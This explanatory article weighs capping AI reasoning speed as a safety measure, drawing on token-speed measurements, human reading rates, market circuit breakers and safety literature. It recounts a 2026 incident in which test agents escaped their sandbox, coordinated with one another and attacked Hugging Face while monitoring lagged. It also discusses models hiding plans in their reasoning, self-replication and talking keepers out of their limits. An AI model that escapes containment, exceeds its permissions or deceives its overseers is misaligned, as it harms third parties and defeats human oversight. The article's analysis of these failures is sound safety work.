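# Capping AI thinking speed to human timescales as a safety measure

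## What "thinking speed" means for AI and for people

Capping AI thinking speed means limiting how fast an artificial intelligence (AI) system reasons, how much computation its copies use in total, or how quickly its work takes effect, so that people have time to follow it and step in. The idea comes from AI safety, the field concerned with keeping advanced AI systems from doing serious harm. The large language models behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude write many times faster than anyone can read, and a company can run thousands of copies of one model at once, while the people who oversee them work no faster than before. Most of the industry treats speed as a selling point, but some researchers and a few companies propose limiting it.

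"Speed" covers several quantities, and limiting one may not limit another. A leading model in late 2026 reads a document hundreds of times faster than a person and types about forty times faster, but may finish a hard task only a few times faster.

### One token after another

A language model handles text in tokens, which average roughly three quarters of an English word. *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), an analysis by the research group Epoch AI, describes the two stages of producing an answer. In the first, called prefill, the chips process every token of the user's input in parallel and store the intermediate results in working memory. In the second, called decoding, the model produces its output one token at a time. For each token, the chips run the whole network once to compute a probability for every possible next token, and the software picks one and appends it to the text. The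 next run needs that token as input, so it cannot start until the previous run has ended.

Speculative decoding loosens this constraint. A small "draft" model predicts several tokens ahead, and the large model checks them all in a single run, keeping those that match its own choices. According to Epoch AI, good implementations roughly triple the output of the decoding stage for a given number of users. Tokens must still be accepted in order, because one wrong prediction invalidates every prediction after it.

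Most leading models also write out a long stretch of reasoning, which the user may never see, before they reply. This reasoning consists of tokens, just as the reply does, so the rate of token production serves as a measure of how fast a model "thinks". It is also why a long chain of reasoning takes time however many chips the model's owner has.

Serial speed is the number of tokens per second that one running copy of a model, called an instance, produces one after another. Throughput is the number of tokens per second from all instances together. Epoch AI modelled a rack of 72 Nvidia chips serving Kimi K2.6, a large open Chinese model, and estimated its throughput at about 400,000 tokens per second if each user gets at least 35. If every user got exactly 35, the rack would serve about 11,400 conversations at once. A 1,000-token answer would take 29 seconds, during which the whole rack would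 produce 11 million tokens. A second rack would double the total output, but each answer would still take 29 seconds.

### How fast people are

People's reading and typing speeds are well measured. Brysbaert (2019), in *How many words do we read per minute?*, pooled 190 studies and found that adults read English non-fiction silently at an average of 238 words per minute and read aloud at 183. Dhakal, Feit and colleagues (2018), in *Observations on Typing from 136 Million Keystrokes*, recorded 168,000 volunteers copying sentences and found an average of 52 words per minute. These speeds are about 5.3 tokens per second for silent reading, 4.1 for reading aloud and 1.2 for typing. Composing is slower than copying, so the typing figure overstates how fast people write new text.

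*The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2025) gives a broader estimate, measuring the information in human behaviour in bits, where one bit settles one yes-or-no choice. An expert typist at 120 words per minute hits about ten keys per second, and English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, which gives 10 bits per second. Tasks as different as solving a Rubik's cube blindfolded and playing a fast video game gave similar rates, although the senses take in something like a billion bits per second. At one bit per character, a model that writes 50 tokens per second puts out about 190 bits per second. The comparison is loose, since not all of a person's thinking is expressed through their fingers, but it suggests that slow hand movements only partly explain why people are slower.

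### How fast models ran in late 2026

The *LLM Leaderboard* from Artificial Analysis, a company that independently tests AI models, lists the serial speed of most commercial models on their standard service. The table compares figures from an autumn 2026 edition with the human ones. The ranges reflect the effort levels a user can choose, which control how much a model reasons before it answers.

| Who or what | Tokens per second | Multiple of silent reading speed |
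|---|---|---|
| Average typist | 1.2 | 0.2 |
| Person reading aloud | 4.1 | 0.8 |
| Person reading silently | 5.3 | 1 |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 50–67 | 9–13 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (Anthropic) | 54–70 | 10–13 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 77–94 | 15–18 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (Google) | 89–99 | 17–19 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Ultrafast service (OpenAI) | up to 750 | up to 142 |
| Celeris-1 | 1,581 | 299 |

These numbers depend a little on how the time is measured. Artificial Analysis used to start timing when the first piece of output arrived, but its *Comparison of Models* now divides the output by the whole request time, including the initial wait. That change probably explains most of why the company's later page on GPT-6 Astra lists only 45 to 49 tokens per second.

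The same model can also run at different speeds for different prices. Anthropic's *Fast mode* documentation lists up to 2.5 times the standard output speed with no change in the model's abilities, which would put Opus 5.5 at around 190 to 235 tokens per second. Fast mode does little to shorten the wait before the first token. Anthropic also sells it for the newer Fable 5.2. OpenAI's *Fast mode for API Customers* lists up to 2.5 times the standard speed for GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI commits to more than 80 tokens per second for enterprise customers. Both companies charge more for faster streams because they cost more to serve.

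Specialised chips can run models much faster. OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) announced GPT-5.6 Sol at up to 750 tokens per second, up to 14 times its standard speed, on hardware from the chip maker Cerebras. Cerebras (2026) says this is the full model, with the same weights and precision. In May, VentureBeat reported that Kimi K2.6, which has a trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), ran at 981 tokens per second on Cerebras chips.

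### Reading, writing and solving

A speed ratio is an AI instance's serial speed divided by the speed of a person doing the same kind of work. The ratio varies widely with the kind of work. GPT-6 Astra is a convenient example because Artificial Analysis has timed it in several ways.

The ratio of AI speed to human speed is largest for reading. Artificial Analysis measures speed with an input of 10,000 tokens, about 7,500 words, which would take an average reader 31 minutes. At its lowest effort setting, GPT-6 Astra began its answer after 3.07 seconds, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra*. That is about 600 times faster, and the true ratio for reading alone must be higher because the three seconds included some reasoning. The cause is prefill, in which the chips process the whole document in parallel, whereas a person reads the words in order.

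Writing has no such shortcut. At 49 tokens per second, the same model writes about 42 times as fast as the average typist and about 9 times as fast as a person reads. The second ratio is the one that matters for supervision. Someone who read for eight hours without a break would get through about 152,000 tokens, which a single instance writes in 51 minutes at 50 tokens per second.

Problem-solving speed is harder to measure, because it depends on how many tokens the solution needs and how long the model spends waiting for other things. Artificial Analysis timed GPT-6 Astra on the tasks in its Intelligence Index, a set of tests in professional work, science and programming. The average task took 3.1 minutes at low effort and 19.2 minutes at maximum effort, while the writing speed hardly changed. Nearly all the extra time went into extra reasoning, which raised the output for the whole test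 from 10 million tokens to 54 million. The score rose from 43 to 57. Artificial Analysis publishes no human times for these tasks, but if a practised person needed two hours for one, the model would be about 39 times as fast at low effort and 6 times as fast at maximum effort. A later edition of Artificial Analysis' *LLM Leaderboard* ranks Claude Fable 5.2 first with a score of 65. At maximum effort it took 41.5 minutes per task, which would make it less than 3 times as fast as the same person. On that assumption, the systems with the best results in late 2026 were not dramatically faster than people at each task.

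Solving speed can also change when serial speed does not. OpenAI reports that on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer through its screen, GPT-6 Astra took about 40 minutes per task in simulations, compared with about 75 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and succeeded more often. The two models write at much the same rate; OpenAI's "14 times" claim implies about 54 tokens per second for Sol's standard service. Astra presumably finishes in fewer steps.

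Token speed can also rise by more than the speed of whole jobs. GPT-5.6 Sol writes up to 14 times faster on Cerebras's hardware, but Cerebras found that whole jobs ran only 5.6 times faster on legal, financial and engineering work and 6.9 times faster on difficult exam questions. These are the company's own tests of a product it sells, so the true gains are unlikely to be larger. If the model wrote 14 times faster throughout, a 5.6-fold speed-up would mean that about 12 per cent of the original time went on things that faster tokens cannot shorten, such as running programs. At higher token speeds, those things take up most of the time.

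### The argument over clock speeds

Much larger ratios circulated before any of these measurements existed. People usually arrived at them by comparing neurons, which fire at most around 100 times per second, with computer chips, which tick about a billion times per second, and concluding that a machine mind would think ten million times faster than a human one. Ege Erdil, then a researcher at Epoch AI, disputed this inference in *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* (2024) by following a single token through the hardware.

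A chip does nothing useful in a single clock tick. Fetching a number from its nearest memory takes about 30 ticks, and from the next nearest 200 to 350. The basic operation of a neural network is multiplying two large grids of numbers. The smallest such multiplication takes about 4.5 microseconds on an Nvidia A100, a chip common at the time, and one large enough to keep the chip busy takes about 100 microseconds. A large language model has on the order of 100 layers, each with at least two multiplications that must happen in sequence. Two hundred multiplications at 100 microseconds each take 20 milliseconds per token, which gives 50 sequential tokens per second. Erdil called this "not too far from human reading speed", though it is nine times the average reading speed Brysbaert found, which is still far less than a factor of ten million.

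Erdil also concluded that the models of early 2024 did not think faster than people in any meaningful sense. By a common estimate, the brain can do about 10^15 arithmetic operations per second, which is comparable to one high-end chip of the time and enough to run a language model at 1,000 to 10,000 tokens per second. The models could work in parallel, however, and he recommended comparing all the arithmetic done by AI with all the arithmetic done by eight billion brains. Token counts allow a rough version of that comparison. Epoch AI estimated that Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which made up about 40 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, could produce between 500 million and 20 billion tokens per second from a model like Kimi K2.6, depending on the length of the inputs. If everyone on Earth typed at the average speed, they would produce about 9 billion tokens per second.

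*Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* drew some good objections. One commenter pointed out that a fast processor gives off about 100,000 times as much heat per cubic centimetre as the brain does, so silicon has room to perform the brain's computation far faster once somebody works out what that computation is. An engineer who works on AI chips calculated that hardware with a dedicated circuit for every connection in a network could run around a million times faster than neurons, but would need some 300,000 times as much silicon as a single chip holds. Another participant doubted this, because signals would take too long to cross such a large device even at the speed of light. Others said that the comparison had no clear meaning while models could not do what people do when they think. Erdil replied that he did expect AI to become faster than people, but disputed the calculation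 based on clock speeds. He also insisted that a measure of thinking speed should account for quality. By raw output alone, a pocket calculator would think faster than GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. GPT-4 produced tokens more slowly than GPT-3.5, its weaker predecessor, but he still considered it the faster thinker on any task of substance.

The figure of 50 tokens per second is out of date. Within a year of the post, Cerebras was running Llama 3.1 405B, then Meta's largest open model, at 969 tokens per second. The limit on conventional chips has also risen. Epoch AI fitted its model to 111 benchmark runs and estimated a fixed delay of about 5 milliseconds per run of the network, compared with Erdil's 20. Even so, the standard services of the strongest models in late 2026 run at only one to two times his estimate of 50 tokens per second, partly because their owners choose to share each chip among many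 users.

His main point has held up better than his number. Cerebras reached 750 tokens per second by putting memory closer to the processors, not by raising the clock speed. Distance from memory was the bottleneck, and a comparison with neurons would not have revealed it. On a conventional system, the model's weights sit in separate memory chips and have to travel to the processor again for every token. Cerebras explains that adding processors raises throughput but soon stops speeding up any single answer, since each additional chip has to synchronise with the rest. Its own chip is an entire silicon wafer with 44 gigabytes of memory spread among 900,000 small processors, so the weights hardly move. One wafer can handle 21 petabytes per second of memory traffic, about 36 times what Epoch AI lists for a whole rack of 72 Nvidia chips.

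Nobody knows how fast AI models could become. *LLMs Can Be Faster Than You Think*, an essay on the writer Gwern Branwen's website, describes a model that finished a small programming task in 1.5 seconds at 1,500 tokens per second. It estimates that shorter chains of reasoning, smaller models trained to imitate the original, and chips with the weights permanently wired in might together cut the time to about 10 milliseconds. That is an informed guess, but none of these methods requires new physics.

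### Three forms of superintelligence and three kinds of cap

Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) brought the distinction between serial speed and throughput into the theory of AI risk. According to the reading-group guide *Superintelligence 5*, the book's third chapter describes three ways an intellect could exceed the human one. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but so much faster that the outside world seems slow to it. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects working together, and does best on tasks that divide into parts. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that people cannot do in practice, though it may not be faster at anything. Bostrom held that each could eventually build the others, so all three could reach the same capabilities in the end, though they differ in what they can do directly.

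The guide uses an everyday example to show why speed and numbers are not interchangeable. Someone who works at ten times normal speed will find a given fact on the internet ten times sooner, while ten people searching side by side will find it only a little sooner than one. Large organisations, a familiar form of collective intellect, can be cleverer than any of their members and still react slowly.

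Proposals to slow AI down fall into three kinds. A serial speed cap limits how fast one instance may think. A cap of 5 tokens per second would hold a model to about the pace of a human reader, though the operator could still divide the work among more copies. A throughput cap limits the computation or tokens that a whole system or organisation may use per unit of time. It bears on Bostrom's collective form, but a single instance can still run as fast as the hardware allows. Review pacing leaves both speed and throughput uncapped, but the AI's work has no effect until people have checked it. A waiting period is a variant that bars a new model from helping to improve later models for a fixed time, however quickly reviewers work.

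## What a speed cap protects against, and what it does not

All of these caps rest on the fact that people need time to notice a problem, decide what to do about it, and act. AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through speed*, a 2024 wiki page by a group that studies the likely effects of advanced AI, applies this fact to existential risk ("x-risk"), meaning a threat to humanity's survival or long-term future. The page argues that advanced AI may bring very rapid change in AI, other technologies and society. People have less control over faster change, because they need time to make choices that are better than random. Events could eventually move so fast that people play almost no part in them, and a future that people have no part in choosing will probably be bad for them.

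AI Impacts compares this to stopping a car. The car travels some distance before the driver reacts and more while braking, and even perfect brakes would shorten only the second distance.

A speed cap needs only the claim that people take time to react, which is hard to dispute. The rest of the argument is shakier. AI Impacts objects that it is unclear whether deliberate steering has much to do with civilisations surviving, or whether AI will speed up progress much more than other technologies did. The argument also seems to apply to many technologies that may not deserve the worry. The most important objection here is that AI will speed up how problems are detected and handled, as well as the problems themselves. If a monitoring program catches a misbehaving model within a second, it matters much less that a person would have taken an hour.

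The argument also covers several kinds of speed, and a limit on tokens per second affects only some of them. AI systems may act much faster than the people whose work they take over, and a serial speed cap addresses this. Developers may also release new AI systems much faster than anyone released comparable technologies before. A serial cap affects that only indirectly, and a waiting period is the more natural remedy. AI Impacts quotes the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's argument that if little calendar time separates the first serious warnings from highly capable agents, the warnings have less time to influence research and decisions. AI may also speed up social change and the invention of other technologies, such as weapons. A throughput cap might slow those if AI is doing the inventing.

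### How much an AI does before anyone stops it

A simple formula covers the first of these cases, in which an AI system acts faster than its overseers can respond:

work done before a stop = number of instances × serial speed × response time

The response time runs from the start of the problem until the AI stops, and covers the time taken to notice the problem, decide what to do and halt the AI. The result is in tokens.

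OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, puts the time to halt the company's research models at 35 seconds. That time starts when the decision is made to stop or pause a job, so it excludes the time taken to notice the problem and make the decision. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes the central system that halts the models. It connects every research job in which a model produces output, and it is built to stop that output if the system itself breaks down.

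A serial cap helps most when the decision to stop an instance comes the moment the trouble starts. In the 35 seconds before it stops, an instance running at 100 tokens per second writes 3,500 tokens, or about 2,600 words. At 5 tokens per second, roughly the speed at which people read, it writes 175 tokens, which is a paragraph. If an agent needs 50 tokens for each command and the reasoning before it, the fast instance gets through 70 commands and the slow one through three. The table adds two less favourable conditions.

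| Situation | At 100 tokens per second | At 5 tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| 1 instance, halted after 35 seconds | 3,500 | 175 |
| 1,000 instances, halted after 35 seconds | 3.5 million | 175,000 |
| 1 instance, unnoticed for a day | 8.64 million | 432,000 |
| 1,000 instances, unnoticed for a day | 8.64 billion | 432 million |

The cap divides the work in every row by 20, but running for a day instead of 35 seconds multiplies it by about 2,500, and running 1,000 instances instead of one multiplies it by 1,000. A single slow instance that nobody notices for a day does 123 times as much work as a fast one that its owner halts after 35 seconds. A thousand slow instances running for a day write 432 million tokens, which would take one person more than eleven working years to read.

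Halving the thinking speed, the response time or the number of instances halves the work, but speed has the least room to change. Few people would want a cap much below 5 tokens per second, which limits the reduction to a factor of about 20 for a typical model. In practice, response times range from seconds to weeks, and the number of instances ranges from one to many thousands. An operator who cuts the response time from a day to 72 minutes gets the same 20-fold reduction without slowing the model.

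The formula can be rearranged to give the time people have to respond. Suppose an operator will accept at most 3,500 tokens of unwanted work. One instance at 100 tokens per second leaves 35 seconds. One instance capped at 5 tokens per second leaves 11 minutes and 40 seconds, enough for somebody to read an alert and phone a colleague. But 1,000 instances with the same cap leave only 0.7 seconds.

The formula uses tokens as a crude measure of harm, and it overlooks that an agent that spends most of its time waiting for programs to run will not slow down in proportion to its token speed. It also assumes a fixed number of instances, so it may understate the cap's benefit. Suppose an agent can start copies of itself and needs two hours of thinking to set each one up. If every copy does the same and there are enough chips, there are 4,096 instances after a day. If the agent is slowed 20-fold, setting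 up a copy takes 40 hours, so not even the first is ready after a day. A cap therefore helps far more against a problem that multiplies than against one that continues at a constant rate, as long as the multiplying depends on thinking and not on copying files.

The formula also covers the objection about faster detection, because an AI monitor shortens the response time, but only if the monitor runs at full speed. Capping every model would slow the monitors too, so a sensible cap would apply to the systems doing the work and exempt the ones monitoring them.

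### The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of some of its models when agents running on them escaped their isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The dates of these events come from OpenAI's technical report and an investigation by the evaluation group METR, with help from Redwood Research, a safety research organisation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) covers the agents' activity up to 13 July. It does not cover how OpenAI detected and stopped the agents, so the dates for that come from OpenAI alone.

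| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 26 June | In an earlier test, agents compromise an internal OpenAI service |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert; on-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
| 4–5 July | The service fails under heavy agent activity; OpenAI finds the compromise and takes the service offline |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its hacking tests |
| 8 July | Agents gain access to the internet and start exchanging messages |
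| 11 July | The attack on Hugging Face begins |
| 13 July | Hugging Face cuts off the agents' access |
| 19 July | OpenAI detects suspicious activity |
| 20 July | OpenAI takes its first containment measures |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses the incident |

OpenAI took its first containment measures twelve days after the activity began, and it noticed nothing for the first eleven. A 35-second halt is negligible next to that delay. By then, the attack on Hugging Face had been over for a week because Hugging Face had ended it. In *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) recounts a detail from OpenAI's own presentation. OpenAI found out it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and learned that they had already been revoked.

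METR counted roughly 1,200 agents that messaged one another, about 700 of which joined the attack. If 700 agents ran all day at 50 tokens per second, they would write about 3 billion tokens. At 5 tokens per second they would write 300 million, still far more than any team could read. Both figures are upper limits, since agents spend part of their time waiting and many of these did not run all day.

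A slower pace would still have delayed the attack on Hugging Face. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, reports that the agents worked out a general way to cheat their test within four hours. The attack began a little over two days after the first message. Suppose a cap had slowed the agents tenfold, from 50 tokens per second to 5. If they had spent all their time thinking, the cheat would have taken up to 40 hours and the attack would have begun in the last days of July or the first of August. If they had spent half their time waiting for programs and for one another, the attack would have begun around 21 July, two days after OpenAI noticed. In either case, OpenAI would have had a chance to step in before the attack.

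This calculation holds the date of detection fixed. OpenAI noticed the agents because of things they did, and slower agents would have done those things later. If a monitor raises an alarm only after a certain amount of suspicious work, slowing the agents tenfold makes the alarm come ten times later, after the same amount of work. On 4 July, the volume of agent activity brought the service down, and that outage led responders to the break-in. A swarm working at a tenth of the pace might never have overloaded the service.

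A cap does help by limiting what the agents can do while people read the alert, find the right colleagues, agree on a course and carry it out. At OpenAI that took about a day, from 19 to 20 July, and a tenfold slowdown would have cut the agents' work during that day by up to nine tenths. A cap also helps when detection comes from a scheduled check, or from an outsider whose timing doesn't depend on what the agents are doing.

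A speed cap would have done little on 27 June. The monitoring worked that day, and responders traced the activity to the test within the company but judged that it could continue. Eight days passed before OpenAI took the compromised service offline. OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some early signals could have prompted an earlier response. Slower agents would have done less in those eight days, but responders would presumably still have let them continue.

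### What deliberate brakes did in stock markets

Financial markets dealt with machines that outran people well before AI companies did, and economists have studied in detail how markets slow them down. Johnson and colleagues (2013), in *Abrupt rise of new machine ecology beyond human response time*, searched US share prices from 2006 to 2011 for sudden moves in which a price ticked at least ten times in the same direction and changed by more than 0.8 per cent. They found 18,520 that lasted less than a second and a half, which is too short for anyone to intervene.

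The best-known brake took effect during the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, which *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (US Commodity Futures Trading Commission and Securities and Exchange Commission, 2010) reconstructs. At 2:32 pm a large fund began selling $4.1 billion of futures, contracts that track the S&P 500 share index, using a program that matched its pace to trading volume and ignored the price. High-speed trading firms bought the contracts and passed them back and forth, trading more than 27,000 in one 14-second stretch while adding only about 200 to their holdings. The program sold faster as volume rose, and the price fell more than 5 per cent in four and a half minutes. At 2:45:28 the exchange's software stopped trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and then began to recover.

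*The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle, Samadi and colleagues, 2017) uses records that identify the account behind each futures trade to compare the crash with the three days before it. The high-speed traders kept trading in their usual way as prices fell, which in those conditions made things worse. This required no bad intent, and it is a fair description of what people fear from fast AI systems in general.

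The five-second pause in futures trading worked because it gave the selling pressure time to ease and buyers, many of them programs, time to come forward. It was far too short for a person to understand a market crash, so it does not prove that slowing machines lets people regain control. The pause did not cover individual shares, which went on falling after the futures had turned, and more than 20,000 trades went through at prices at least 60 per cent away from those of moments before. The exchanges could later cancel those trades because a trade is a record in a ledger, but most of what an AI agent could do by mistake is harder to reverse.

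People do not always use extra time well. In August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital released faulty software that sent millions of unintended orders into the market. According to a 2013 Securities and Exchange Commission order against the firm, Knight's systems had sent staff 97 emails referring to the error before the market opened, and nobody acted on them. Once the losses started, engineers made the problem worse by removing the new code from the servers where it was working correctly. The firm lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. At half the speed, it might have lost half as much, but its staff would still have misdiagnosed the problem.

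Longer halts give people time to think, but their record is mixed. In January 2016 China introduced a rule that stopped share trading for 15 minutes after a 5 per cent fall and for the rest of the day after a 7 per cent fall. Both limits were reached on the first trading day of the year and again three days later, when the market closed for the day within half an hour of opening. The regulator dropped the rule after four trading days. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov, Wang and colleagues, 2024) offers an explanation based on a mathematical model of traders who share risk. In the model, traders hurry to sell as the price nears the limit, before a halt traps them, so the rule makes prices more volatile and a halt more likely. The US version, with a first limit at 7 per cent, halted trading four times in March 2020. A working group set up by the exchanges concluded that the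 halts calmed the market and did no harm. The exchanges were in effect assessing their own rule, though nothing like the Chinese collapse occurred.

It is an open question whether AI agents that knew a halt was coming would similarly rush to finish their tasks first. A permanent cap avoids this problem because there is no threshold to race against.

The IEX stock exchange permanently delays every incoming order by 350 microseconds by sending it through 38 miles of coiled optical fibre. The exchange's own computers follow prices elsewhere without the delay. When a share price moves on another exchange, a fast trader may try to buy on IEX at the old price, but by the time the order leaves the coil, IEX has updated the prices of waiting orders that are pegged to the market. The delay is about 700 times shorter than a human reaction, so it gives people no time to act. It protects them by letting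 the exchange's computers act before the fast trader's order arrives.

Edwin Hu, an economist at the Securities and Exchange Commission, studied the effect of IEX's delay in *Intentional Access Delays, Market Quality, and Price Discovery* (2018). IEX had moved shares onto its new exchange in stages during 2016, so Hu could compare them before and after the move. Trading costs fell and prices reflected information somewhat better, contrary to the predictions of the delay's opponents. IEX handled only a few per cent of US trading, so large effects in either direction were unlikely.

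*Every Cloud Has a Silver Lining* (Shkilko and Sokolov, 2020) uses the weather as a cleaner natural experiment. The fastest firms send prices between Chicago and the New York area by microwave, and rain or snow along the route interrupts the signal. The fastest traders then temporarily lose their speed advantage, at times nobody chose. Trading costs fell during these interruptions.

The effect of a delay depends on who is exempt from it. In 2015 a Canadian exchange, TSX Alpha, imposed a random delay of one to three milliseconds on most incoming orders but exempted certain orders from traders who were offering to buy or sell. Chen, Foley, Goldstein and colleagues (2017) found in *The Value of a Millisecond* that the exempted traders could withdraw their offers when they saw a large order coming. Those traders profited, and costs rose across the market. Alpha had exempted competitors in the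 market, whereas IEX exempted a neutral pricing system. For AI, this is a reason to let monitors run fast and not to exempt the customers who pay the most.

### What slowness leaves untouched

All the market cases involve programs that did simple things too quickly, and slowing such programs removes most of the danger. AI systems may also be dangerous because of what they do, regardless of speed.

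A speed cap does little to prevent harmful acts that take only a few tokens. A command that deletes a database or sends a payment takes perhaps 20 tokens, which is four seconds at 5 tokens per second and a fifth of a second at 100. Even a capped agent would finish before anyone could intervene. For irreversible steps, the operator should require a person's approval beforehand, and with that in place the agent's speed makes little difference.

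A model can deceive people at any speed, since a false progress report takes no more tokens than a true one. A cap at reading speed would let one person follow one instance's written reasoning as it appears. This helps only if someone is reading and the model writes its reasoning honestly, without leaving out its real plan.

A speed cap would do little to prevent persuasion, which already happens at human speed. Even a model capped at 5 tokens per second can keep up with a telephone call. The cap would limit how many people one instance could talk to, but the operator could add instances, and each listener would hear the same arguments at the same pace.

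The most fundamental of these objections is that a speed cap delays a model's answers without necessarily changing them. At 5 tokens per second, an average test task that takes GPT-6 Astra 19 minutes at maximum effort would take up to 3.2 hours, with the same result. A cap makes a model less capable only when it has a deadline, since it then has to reason less or give up. That could matter a great deal in defending against a cyberattack, but it hardly matters in planning something over weeks.

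Slowing an AI down also does not make its better plans easier to understand. In March 2016, the Go program AlphaGo made a move in its second game against the champion Lee Sedol that professional commentators first took for a mistake. It turned out to be one of the strongest moves of the match. The game lasted hours and Lee thought for more than ten minutes before replying, so the commentators had time to study the move, but they did not understand it well enough to judge it. In Bostrom's terms, a cap removes the advantage of a speed superintelligence but leaves a quality superintelligence with nearly all of its advantage.

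A speed cap protects best against harm that comes from a long series of ordinary actions, each of which a person could judge given enough time. Examples include trading programs and an agent working its way step by step through someone else's network. The cap helps least when a single action is enough to cause harm, or when people couldn't judge the actions even with plenty of time.

### Buying time

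In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom described limits on an AI's abilities, which he called capability control, as at best "a temporary and auxiliary measure", because sooner or later people will want to use the full abilities of their systems, and by then those systems must have the right goals. Slowing an AI is a form of stunting, one of the types of capability control he described. The reading-group guide *Superintelligence 13* says such measures seem only to stall a superintelligence, and that a less careful developer's system may overtake one that is held back. It adds that this may be too pessimistic, since a controlled AI could be almost as useful as an uncontrolled one that shared its owner's goals, or could at least help bring about a more stable situation.

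*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) defines a capability–control gap, G = C_AI − C_control, where C_AI is what AI systems can do that has serious consequences and C_control is people's combined ability to understand, monitor, constrain and interrupt those systems. In these terms, a speed cap adds a fixed amount, K, to control on the day it takes effect. If capability keeps growing faster than control by r units per year, the gap returns to its old size after K ÷ r years. The cap only delays the gap's growth by that long, unless people use the time to make control grow faster.

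Nobody can put numbers into this algebra because, as Sienicki and Sienicki say, neither quantity has an agreed measure. They add that a widening gap does not by itself prove that control is inadequate, since existing safeguards may be stronger than needed. The algebra is still useful because it shows that the disagreement over caps is about r. People who dismiss caps as mere delay assume that r stays the same during the delay, while people who favour them assume that reviewers, monitors and safety researchers will use the time to reduce it.

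The usual reply to Bostrom is that these people don't have enough time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made a version of this argument after the Hugging Face incident, as one reason for companies to improve their models more slowly. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he wrote that the 2023 calls for a slowdown made little sense to him because nobody had a good answer for what to do with the extra time. Models then were too weak to deceive anyone or to act coherently on their own. Studying them to learn about dangerous AI would have been like studying bacteria to learn about human psychology. Current models do misbehave in instructive ways, and he believes an extra year or two of work on them could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

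Amodei's evidence is his own judgement, and he runs a company that would gain if its rivals had to slow down too. His proposal would also give researchers months or years between generations of models, whereas a serial speed cap gives the person on call a few more minutes during an incident, or with luck a few more days. The extra time helps if that person has a clear alert, the authority to stop the job and a working stop button. OpenAI's staff had eight days in June and July, but for most of that time no one had decided to stop.

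## Slowing down a single AI system

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom suggested stunting an AI by running it on hardware that is slow or short of memory, or by restricting the information that reaches it. He thought the right amount of stunting would be hard to find. With too little, the AI may still be clever enough to find a way of making itself smarter. If the developer stunts it too much, it is just ordinary software, and somebody else builds the dangerous system a little later.

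In the discussion under *Superintelligence 13*, one reader argued that slowing an AI should be easier to get right than removing particular abilities. A sedative slows communication across the whole brain fairly predictably, while a stroke destroys some parts and spares others, with results that vary widely between patients. The analogy is loose, but it points to the main attraction of limiting speed, which is that nobody has to list the dangerous skills first.

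### Copying human limits

*Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity* (Trazzi and Yampolskiy, 2018) proposes deliberately holding artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work, at or below the level of an average person. The phrase "artificial stupidity" came from chatbots that make typing errors to pass for human, and from video games whose designers make enemies miss their first shot so that the player has time to notice the attack. To set limits for an AGI, Trazzi and Yampolskiy collected estimates of what the human brain can do and turned most of them into caps.

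| Resource | Human limit | Limit for the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Long-term storage | At most 10^15 bits, at one bit per synapse | Far less; anything above 10 gigabytes is unsafe |
| Working memory | About seven items | Two or three pointers to stored items |
| Vision | About 100 milliseconds for a complex image | A delay that grows with the image's size and complexity |
| Decisions | Time grows in proportion to the information content of the choice (Hick's law) | The same rule |
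| Computation | At most 10^17 operations per second | Fewer than a person needs for the same task |
| Clock speed | Brain rhythms of roughly 5 to 80 cycles per second | No figure |

They gave no figure for clock speed because the brain does far more in parallel than a computer does. A processor running at ten cycles per second would probably never show general intelligence in real time.

The 10-gigabyte limit was meant to stop the AI from carrying a copy of English Wikipedia, which took up about 12 gigabytes compressed. Trazzi and Yampolskiy thought that far less might be enough for general intelligence, and cited Alan Turing's 1950 paper on machine intelligence for a figure of ten million bits. They appear to have misread Turing, who wrote that engineers of his day could build a machine with that much storage, and guessed that a convincing conversation might require up to a billion bits.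 The limit also looks odd now that language models exist. At half a byte per parameter, 10 gigabytes holds about 20 billion parameters, so the limit would rule out the trillion-parameter Kimi K2.6 but allow a nine-billion-parameter model, which has already absorbed much of what is in an encyclopaedia.

Trazzi and Yampolskiy thought hardware limits would not be enough. Evolution did not design the brain to use every operation efficiently, so an AI might do much more with the same number of operations per second. A slow AI could still be a quality superintelligence. It could also rewrite itself or buy computing power online. They therefore added a ban on self-modification, with encrypted source code to make self-modification harder, and a list of human biases to build in. The planning fallacy, for example, would make the AI bad at planning a takeover, and the spotlight effect would make it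 behave as if someone were always watching.

They give a weak answer to the worry that the AI might talk its keepers into lifting the limits. They say that an AI of at most human ability would lack the persuasive power, but people of ordinary ability regularly talk employees into handing over passwords. They do concede that an AI so heavily constrained may not be generally intelligent at all, and that the design offers no route to a safe superintelligence.

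Conjecture's *Cognitive Emulation* (2023), a research agenda from a London AI company, also takes people as the model, but it copies how they reason, not how fast. For example, Conjecture wanted a system that plays chess well to reason the way a good human player does. Engineers would build such systems from parts they understand, with as little opaque computation as possible, so that they could predict what a system can do and keep it within human range.

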